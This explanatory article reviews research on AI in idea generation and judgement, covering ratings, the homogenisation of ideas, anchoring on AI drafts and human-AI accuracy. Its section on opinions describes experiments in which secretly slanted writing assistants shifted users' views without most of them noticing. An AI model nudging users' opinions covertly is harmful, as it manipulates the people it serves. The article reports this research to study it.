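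Ratings are also a weak guide to which individual ideas will succeed. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after testing were mostly weakly related, and reviewers tended to find the AI ideas that had excited them most less exciting after testing. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a judge compared 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tried. From the text alone, the judge preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to the literature didn't prevent this.

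Novelty in particular can mislead AI judges. *HindSight* (2026) checked 200 AI research ideas against later papers. Ideas that an AI judge had rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29. The expert reviews in *IdeaTaste* suggest that ideas more often fail to match because they are weak than because they are ahead of their time.

Ratings can therefore be used to shorten a long list, but not to determine whether AI or people had the better ideas. If the team developing a product for students uses a survey to draw up a shortlist, it should include some of its own ideas in case the survey is biased towards the AI's. It would then learn more from asking students to pay a small deposit for each product than from surveying them again.

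## Does using AI for ideas make everyone's ideas more alike?

Buyers or experts can rate an idea highly without knowing that other teams have had the same one. AI-generated ideas usually resemble one another more than people's ideas do. When many people use the same AI system, their own work can become more alike too, an effect called homogenisation. The size of the effect depends on whether everyone starts from the same AI ideas and on who writes the final version.

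### Measuring how alike ideas are

To compare hundreds of ideas, researchers usually have a program turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

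The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. A common measure of a set's diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of all its pairs. Among the student products that Terwiesch and colleagues studied, an adjustable book holder lies close to a laptop riser and far from a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack.

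Similarity scores from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the program used to calculate them, the kind of text, and whether researchers compare ideas in pairs or with the group's average. Without AI, people's product ideas scored about 0.22 in one study, and people's short stories scored about 0.90 in another.

Another approach is to label each text with its main idea and count the distinct ideas. This can give a different result from cosines. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) compared AI models with 109 people at thinking up unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a key. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were 31% as diverse as the people's when measured by cosines, but 72% as diverse when measured by how often two answers named different uses. Some of the similarity measured by cosines was therefore probably in the phrasing.

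### One model's ideas

The 200 student ideas in the product study had an average similarity of 0.22. GPT-4's ideas averaged 0.41 with the students' instructions alone and 0.43 with the six examples added. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas to test whether GPT-4's ideas were more alike only because of their writing style. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so most of the extra similarity was in the products themselves.

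They then reanalysed three earlier studies and found that AI's ideas were less diverse than people's in every comparison. The gap was small for GPT-3's suggested uses for objects (0.19 against 0.17) and much larger for GPT-4's business ideas. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), one set of studies found that each human essay added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as a GPT-4 essay.

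Comparing one AI system with fifty students is the relevant comparison when fifty people all ask the same system for ideas. Those people's ideas may be even more alike than the ideas in a single AI list. GPT-4o's ideas had a diversity of 0.68 when it wrote them in batches of 100, but only 0.45 when it produced each idea in a separate conversation. A model can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions only within the same conversation, so people who each ask for one idea may all get the obvious one.

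In this sample, the ideas GPT-4 missed were mostly unusual products that people didn't want to buy. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less willing people were to buy the product. The students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. But 200 ideas from each are too few to show whether GPT-4 would also miss a very rare hit.

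### People who use the same model

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an early experiment on what happens when people turn AI's ideas into their own work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, they asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

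Access to one AI idea raised novelty scores by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness scores, which measured whether a story suited its readers and could become a published book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. But the stories in both AI groups were more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. Doshi and Hauser report these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of similarity scores among unaided writers. The similarity score was already about 90, so it rose by only about 1%.

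Such a small rise can still be a large effect in standard deviations if scores vary little from text to text. Holzner and colleagues pooled experiments that compared the diversity of people's ideas with and without AI, and found a large loss of diversity with AI (g = −0.86, 95% CI −1.33 to −0.40). That estimate rests on six observations from four studies, with 1,017 participants. Two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and share a control group. Another comes from a study that compared stories by people with stories by 60 language models, so it may be weak evidence about people working with AI. Removing one outlying result shrinks the effect to −0.66. The pooled result is good evidence that diversity fell in these experiments, but the loss elsewhere could be very different in size.

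How people and AI divide the work also affects diversity. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) tested several divisions on eight tasks, such as writing a short story from three given words or explaining why the stars might be disappearing one by one. They collected 50 texts for each division of each task. Diversity fell most when the final text came straight from the AI, as it would if people copied it. When AI supplied only the ideas and people wrote the text, the explanations were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were slightly less diverse. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text than when the roles were reversed.

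This favours the exploratory role, in which AI offers ideas for people to develop. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured diversity with vectors, so if two people write up the same AI idea in their own words, their texts may look more different than their ideas are.

### When AI adds variety

Diversity also depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for a group in which a share x of people use it:

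diversity = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

Suppose diversity is 0.6 among people working alone (D_H) and 0.5 among those using AI (D_A), and the average difference between a text from one group and a text from the other (D_HA) is 0.7. If nobody uses AI, overall diversity is 0.6. If half the people use it, diversity rises to 0.625, because the two groups tend to have different ideas. If everyone uses it, diversity falls to 0.5.

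These values are invented, but several of the curves in the study did peak at partial adoption. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups, so the curves don't show what happens when people choose whether to use AI.

The formula may help explain an experiment that seems to contradict the others. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants looked at example ideas before suggesting new uses for an object. Including AI ideas among the human examples increased the diversity of participants' ideas but did not affect their average creativity.

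The participants saw AI ideas alongside human examples and couldn't ask AI for help with their own answers. The result is evidence that seeing some AI ideas can broaden people's thinking. It doesn't conflict with the finding that people's stories become more alike when they all start from the same prompt to the same model.

### Do different models have different ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubt that teams' ideas would stay varied if each team used a different model. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity among a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about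 success and wealth.

For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a format and a rough length. They compared model answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.71 between two models' answers is therefore weak evidence that the answers express the same idea.

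A smaller effect remains. Jiang and colleagues used a setting meant to increase variety, yet 61% of their pairs scored above 0.8, compared with between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas.

In one case, counting ideas gives stronger evidence of sameness. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90% compared time to a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, and the answers were, if anything, more concentrated than it suggested. Time isn't a typical topic, though, because it was among the least varied of the 12 they tested.

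People have also compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither paper can show that the models' answers are less varied than people's. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Getting more varied ideas from AI

Terwiesch and colleagues tested several remedies on the student product task. Chain-of-thought prompting had the model draft short ideas, make them more different from one another, and then write the final versions. Other prompts gave the model an invented persona, such as a nursing student who works nights, or a design constraint, such as a product that folds flat. The table shows diversity as 1 minus average similarity, so higher scores mean more varied ideas.

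| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| **Students** | 0.773 |
| **Four models from different companies, pooled** | 0.763 |
| **GPT-4o with random personas** | 0.757 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model** | 0.756 |
| **GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified** | 0.739 |
| **GPT-4o with random design constraints** | 0.735 |
| **GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting** | 0.698 |
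| **GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt** | 0.679 |
| **GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt** | 0.585 |
| **GPT-4o making existing ideas bolder** | 0.575 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.495 |
| **GPT-4o with one idea per conversation** | 0.452 |

Most models released after the original GPT-4 recovered part of the lost diversity, but progress was uneven, and o3-mini, one of the newest models in the test, kept proposing desk organisers. The test included no models released after early 2025. Azad and Baten found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the later GPT-5.4 were also less varied than people on all three of their tasks.

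Pooling ideas from four companies' models made them almost as varied as the students' ideas, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the pool was barely more varied than GPT-4 Turbo's ideas alone, which seems to fit Jiang and colleagues' warning that different models often agree. The main advantage of pooling may be that a team doesn't need to know in advance which model gives the most varied ideas.

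Personas worked well for student products, but they don't reliably make AI's ideas more diverse. When Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from a contest for environmentally sustainable business ideas, random personas made AI's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. But in Azad and Baten's tests, a mixture of personalities raised diversity in eight of nine cases. The diversity of GPT-5.4's smartphone slogans rose from 18% to 93% of the human level.

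In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested whether varied AI ideas keep people's own work varied. They repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with plots from ten AI personas, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Across 97 stories, average similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one AI plot and 90.2 with up to five, so there was no sign that AI made the stories more alike.

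The sample was small, but the margins of error rule out increases as large as Doshi and Hauser estimated. A more serious problem is that the effect of the personas can't be separated from that of the newer model. The plots came from GPT-4o, while the original experiment used GPT-4, and no group received GPT-4o plots from an ordinary prompt.

Asking a model to be original has mixed results. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make ideas bolder, many products ended up with added scents. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. With the most effective rewordings, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that were hard to classify. The effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily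 than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could be due to chance.

A team can also ask the AI for more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's ideas covered students' ideas by the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the AI list grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. Ten times as many ideas closed only about an eighth of the distance, though the paper describes this as approaching human-level coverage. For the hardest student idea to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

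Using the students' own problems was an easier way to add variety. When GPT-4o proposed new solutions to problems that students had identified, diversity rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Ideas can stay varied even when AI produces the final versions, as long as people don't all start from the same question.

### Narrower science

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a non-experimental study accepted by *Nature*, found that natural scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But science as a whole concentrated on a narrower set of topics.

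As in the story experiment, individuals did better while the group became less varied. But the study covers AI assistance in research generally, including data analysis as well as idea generation. Scientists may be moving towards topics with plenty of existing data because AI is most useful there, even if they never ask it what to study. The study also can't fully establish that AI caused the differences, since ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt it. A narrower focus has some advantages, because more people working on the same question can check one another's results and reach a practical solution sooner.

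### Ten teams and one list

A tool can help every user and still leave the group worse off. Suppose ten teams work independently to find the best solution to a problem, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

Now suppose that all ten teams use the same AI list, which has a 50% chance of including the best solution, and that any team will recognise it if it is there. Each team's chance of finding it rises from 30% to 50%. But the teams now succeed or fail together, so the chance that all ten miss it is also 50%.

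| | Chance for each team | Average number of teams that find it | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All work alone** | 30% | 3 | 3% |
| **All use one AI list** | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| **Five use the list, five work alone** | 50% or 30% | 4 | 8% |
| **Each uses a separate, unrelated AI list** | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| **All work alone first, then add the shared list** | 65% | 6.5 | 1.4% |

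Whether the shared list is a good choice depends on who benefits from a discovery. If the teams are ten schools, each choosing its own timetable, a solution that one school finds may do little for the others. The shared list is then better than working alone, because on average five schools succeed instead of three. If the teams are ten laboratories looking for a treatment, one success can help everyone, but the shared list lowers the chance of finding the treatment from 97% to 50%.

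In the last row of the table, teams do better than those working alone on every measure. This assumes that each team writes down its own ideas before seeing the list and keeps them afterwards. If the list leads teams to abandon their own ideas, the results move back towards those in the second row.

Real groups fall between these cases. Teams that read the same journals aren't fully independent even without AI, and lists from different models overlap.

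### Why checking one idea doesn't reveal the loss

Diversity is a property of a set, so nobody can judge it from a single idea. A manager who reviews one team's work sees a good list, with a better chance of containing the best solution (50%) than the team would have had without AI. The manager would have to see the other nine teams' lists to notice that all ten are the same. Similarly, Doshi and Hauser's raters each read a few stories and scored the AI-assisted ones higher. The rise in similarity appeared only when a program compared each story with all the others in its group.

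Azad and Baten call this an evaluation blind spot and propose a formula for its cost. If X other people use the same model, the share of an idea's distinctiveness that a user loses is

1 − e^(−XΔ)

where Δ is how much more alike the model's ideas are than people's ideas for the same task. For GPT-5.4's smartphone slogans, Δ was 0.331, so the loss would be 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the formula treats extra similarity as the chance of a clash, and two slogans can have similar vectors without customers confusing them. The formula does show why a model that looks harmless when one person tries it can become a problem once a whole industry uses it.

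This weakens the argument for the allocation rule that bad ideas do no harm because people can discard them. Discarding bad ideas can't recover a good idea that nobody had. People can also measure how alike the ideas in a set are, even when there is no right answer to check each idea against.

Better review by each team wouldn't solve the problem, because each team still gains from using the list. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that are good for each person leave the group worse off. Someone overseeing all ten teams could compare their lists, give them different starting problems, or ask a few of them to work without AI. In the example, keeping three teams off the shared list would cut the chance that all ten teams miss the best solution from 50% to 17%.

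## Do people still judge for themselves after seeing an AI draft?

The example of the ten teams assumed that any team would recognise the best solution on an AI's list. The allocation rule, which lets AI supply ideas and drafts, similarly assumes that people will judge them as independently as if they had worked alone. In experiments with doctors, competition screeners and essay writers, AI text often changed people's conclusions, and many of the essay writers didn't notice.

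### Four effects of seeing AI's answer first

Anchoring is the pull of a first number, draft or suggestion on a person's later judgement. Psychologists can measure it by showing one group a high number and another group a low one, asking both for the same estimate, and comparing the median answers:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

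Suppose half of a company's managers see an AI forecast of 20 sales a week and the other half see a forecast of 60. If the two groups' median estimates are 32 and 48, the index is (48 − 32) / (60 − 20) = 0.4. An index of 0 means the forecast had no effect, and an index of 1 means the median estimates were as far apart as the forecasts.

An anchor can influence people's estimates even when it is obviously irrelevant. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Dividing the 20-point gap between the estimates by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of 0.36.

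Design fixation is a similar effect in which people who have seen one design keep reusing its features. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) showed participants an example design and asked them to sketch ideas. One group had no help, one could search Google for images, and one used an AI image generator. The researchers counted how many of the example's 14 main features reappeared in each sketch. Compared with people who had no help, those with the image generator stayed closer to the example and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. The AI seems to have strengthened a fixation that people already had, because the example came from the researchers. Participants may have described the example in their prompts and received more pictures like it.

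Over-reliance means following advice more often than its quality justifies. Unlike anchoring, it usually involves trust. A doctor who approves a wrong answer because the AI is normally right is relying on it too much, but one who approves a right answer is not. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore need to know which advice was right. Without ground truth, they can count how often people follow the AI's advice, but they can't tell how often people should have followed it.

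The remaining effect is that when people write with AI, their opinions shift towards the text it suggests, even if they never asked for advice.

One draft can have all four effects. An AI-written business plan might contain a sales forecast, a sketch of the product, a recommendation to go ahead and a consistently optimistic tone. Hiding the forecast until the team has made its own would deal with only the first effect.

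### Doctors who edit AI replies

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal that lets patients message their doctors, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. More than 100 health systems now use AI to help staff with these messages, often by drafting a reply for a doctor to edit. Human review should work well here because the reviewer is an expert and many of the mistakes are checkable.

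Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to edit 18 drafts each in a simulation, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

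For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and between seven and nine sent the draft without any edits. At least four doctors per faulty draft therefore edited it but left the error in, so doctors who edit a draft haven't necessarily checked it. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

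Every doctor worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the child's diabetes when writing their own replies. It does show that the doctors missed most of the errors in the drafts they reviewed. No error was caught by more than 35% of them, slightly below the 38% catch rate that the worker in Huang and colleagues' invented example needed for delegation to raise accuracy.

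A draft can also change advice without containing an obvious error. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston answered simulated messages on their own and then edited GPT-4 drafts. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other doctors noted which of ten kinds of content the replies contained, such as an instruction to come in for an examination.

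The edited replies had a mix of content similar to the AI drafts and very different from the replies the doctors wrote alone. The drafts gave more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but less often told the patient to come in or explained what the doctor would do next. Doctors also agreed with one another more when they started from drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from 0.10 to 0.52.

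Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. A less worrying explanation is that doctors may have seen no reason to delete correct self-care advice, even if they would never have written it themselves. This explains the missing instructions less well, since a doctor who wanted to see the patient could have added a sentence saying so. Such omissions can be serious. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors thought the unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one they thought it could cause death, mostly because the AI had misjudged how urgent the case was.

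The study was small, and the doctors always wrote alone first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. The greater agreement could mean that the drafts reminded everyone of the same good advice, or that everyone made the same omissions.

In practice, clinicians often do not use AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was generally low in live trials and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Use was higher in a hospital that tested drafts in a language other than English. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians there chose to start from the draft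 in 58% of cases, and that those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words.

These figures are somewhat reassuring, because a doctor who rejects a draft has judged it. They are weaker evidence that doctors judge the drafts they keep, since a doctor who keeps 86% of a draft may have found it excellent or may have skimmed it.

Reading the drafts also takes up much of the time they save. In the non-English trial, clinicians who used the draft wrote their replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so their total time on messages was about the same. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which draws on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing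 the reply.

### Screening ideas without a right answer

The choice of which ideas deserve a closer look often can't be checked against ground truth, whereas a medical reply can turn out to be wrong. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied such a choice at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In 2024 they had 72 people with ties to the programme and 156 students and recent graduates screen 48 entries to a competition for health projects.

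An entry had to meet five criteria. The programme's staff considered three objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the competition's question, and depended on technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. These labels are debatable, since completeness seems easier to judge than whether a project addresses a broad question about health.

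Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per entry. The table shows how often their decision matched GPT-4's recommendation. Screeners working alone didn't see the recommendation, so the first column shows how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

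| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| **Fail on objective criteria** | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| **Fail on subjective criteria** | 24% | 44% | 56% |

When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, written reasons raised agreement by another 12 percentage points. They made no clear difference when it recommended passing an entry, or failing one on objective criteria. Experts were about as easily influenced as the students when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry.

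The screeners still trusted GPT-4 more on objective criteria. When it recommended a fail on these criteria, it reversed 56% of the passes they would have given on their own if it gave no reasons, and 48% if it did. On subjective criteria, it reversed 27% without reasons and 42% with them. The screeners were therefore fairly sceptical of AI on matters of opinion until they read its argument, which they could not check against any fact.

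Screeners may have been sensible to follow the AI. Judges from the programme rated the entries separately. When screeners worked alone, the entries they passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than the ones they failed. This gap was 0.37 points when screeners saw GPT-4's recommendations and 0.31 when they also saw its reasons. For expected impact, the three gaps were 0.21, 0.36 and 0.29. For feasibility, the gap was slightly larger with reasons (0.44) than with recommendations alone (0.42). The recommendations seem to have helped screeners pick entries that the judges liked, while the reasons made them follow GPT-4 more often without clearly improving their choices.

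The judges' ratings are only proxies for whether a project would improve anyone's health. The researchers had also set GPT-4 to be strict, because the programme wanted to reject more than half the entries. It recommended passing 42% of them, while screeners working alone passed 68%. Screeners who moved towards GPT-4's recommendations were therefore partly moving towards the programme's own policy. But they did change their standard, and if an organisation had set the AI's threshold badly, their standard would have become worse.

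### Opinions that move while people write

Under the allocation rule, a person might have AI help with an essay but form their own opinion on the issue. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can still do this when the AI favors one side. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

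People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people simply copied the suggestions. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half their effect on the essays (0.5). Most people didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed called its suggestions unbalanced.

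Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), who include four of the five original researchers, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in education with an AI assistant that favoured the tests. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. The roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions also moved towards the AI's position.

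For the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who had a slanted AI assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not change.

Because the two teams overlap so much, the later work extends the first experiment but isn't an independent replication. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants one-sided and measured opinions only in the short term. An ordinary assistant may have a weaker slant, but people would use it far more often. Nobody can say whether the new opinions were worse than the old ones, because no fact settles whether social media is good for society. For the same reason, the writers couldn't learn from any later result that their opinion had moved.

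### Can people protect their own judgement?

In interviews after the competition study, several screeners suggested writing down their own opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues didn't test this, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that used this order. On each of 300 trials, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed.

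Participants therefore kept two-thirds of their contested answers. Their judgements also became more biased as they worked with the AI, so a person's first answer is less independent if they have already seen many of the AI's answers to similar cases. Writing down the first answer still helps, regardless of the person's willpower, because a colleague can then see which answers changed and ask why.

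Asking people for their own judgment before they see an AI draft is more practical for some tasks than others. Writing down a forecast or a pass-or-fail decision takes seconds once a person has reached it. But the cancer doctors' own replies averaged only 34 words, and a doctor who has already written one has little use for a draft. Asking for an opinion first also requires the person to study the whole case, which removes most of the time saved by delegation.

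Another possible remedy is to delay the AI's output so that people have time to think, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jakesch and colleagues scored essays from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). The assistant shifted essays by 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. However, participants chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have cared more about the subject or had firmer opinions. Even if the extra time caused the whole difference, it removed only about half of the effect.

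Showing people several drafts that disagree might stop any one of them from becoming the anchor. If a manager sees forecasts of both 20 and 60, their effects on the manager's own estimate may roughly cancel out. Lane and colleagues propose a version of this for screening, in which several models or prompts assess each idea, but they haven't tested it. It works only if the drafts disagree, and drafts from one model are often similar. Reading five drafts also takes about five times as long as reading one.

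Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift in people's opinions. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning might have to appear alongside the biased suggestion.

A reflection prompt requires more of people than a warning does, because they have to answer a question before they can continue. The competition study provides only weak evidence that this could help. When GPT-4 gave reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria, screeners who clicked through more of the material overruled it more often. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence, in which case making everyone click more would do little. A specific question would probably help more than a general request to think carefully. For example, before showing the draft, a portal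 could require the doctor to enter how soon the patient needs to be seen, since misjudged urgency caused most of the harmful drafts in the cancer study.

### What an anchored judgement is worth

An anchored judgement can be more accurate than an independent one. Suppose a manager's final estimate is 60% their own view and 40% the AI's forecast, which corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.4. If the AI's forecast is 10 sales too high, the manager's estimate rises by 4. But the manager's own errors also shrink by 40%. If the two sets of errors are unrelated and equally large on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the final error is

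√(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72

Seeing the forecast therefore helps the manager. It helps a group less if all its members see the same forecast, because averaging their estimates cancels out their own errors but not the AI's. The table shows the standard deviation of the error under the same assumptions.

| | One manager | Average of ten managers |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers estimate alone** | 1.00 | 0.32 |
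| **Managers see the AI's forecast first** | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| **Managers estimate alone, and someone then averages in the AI's forecast** | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Ten anchored managers do worse as a group than ten who never saw the AI's forecast, even though each anchored manager does better individually. The method in the last row gives the best results because it uses the forecast without letting it influence the managers' own estimates. The figures would change if the AI were much better or much worse than the managers.

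Anchoring also hides disagreement. Suppose the company investigates whenever a manager and the AI differ by more than 10 sales. A manager who would have been 15 away from the AI's forecast is only 9 away after seeing it, so nobody investigates. Agreement from a manager who has already read the forecast is weaker evidence that it is right than agreement from one who reached the same number alone.

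The allocation rule depends on people judging independently of the AI, which is easiest to ensure when there are facts to check against. For example, a team member can check a rival product's price in the market summary against the rival's website, which is unaffected by what the AI wrote. The doctors' results show that people often skip such checks, but a manager can require them.

The choice of which idea to fund is more exposed to AI's influence, because there is no source to check it against. If AI has written the list, described each idea and explained its advantages, it has already influenced a verdict the team considers its own. The rule has no safeguard against this, since it treats generating ideas and judging them as separate jobs. The team could agree on its criteria and rank its own ideas before asking AI for the list, then have one member score the AI's ideas from plain descriptions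 that leave out the arguments for them.

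## Do humans add value on judgements that have a right answer?

The allocation rule keeps checkable judgements for people. That makes sense if people get more of them right than AI does, or if a person who sees AI's answer improves on it. Researchers can test both by scoring people, AI and the two together against the right answers on the same cases. On average, people working with AI have done better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

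### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together, which gave 370 comparisons.

People did considerably better with AI than without it (g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74). But human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). If only task performance mattered, an organisation would on average have got better results by finding out whether its people or its AI performed better and using only that one.

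Whether combining people and AI helped depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust AI on it.

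Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the pattern. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| **Classifying bird images** | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

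The last column shows the calculated accuracy if people always knew whether to trust themselves or AI, assuming that their errors and AI's are unrelated. They would then fail only when both were wrong, which for the hotel reviews would be 0.45 × 0.27, or 12%, of cases. People came fairly close to that accuracy on the bird images, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every answer AI gave.

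A little arithmetic shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Suppose AI is right with probability a. The reviewer turns a share c of its wrong answers into right ones, but also turns a share f of its right answers into wrong ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

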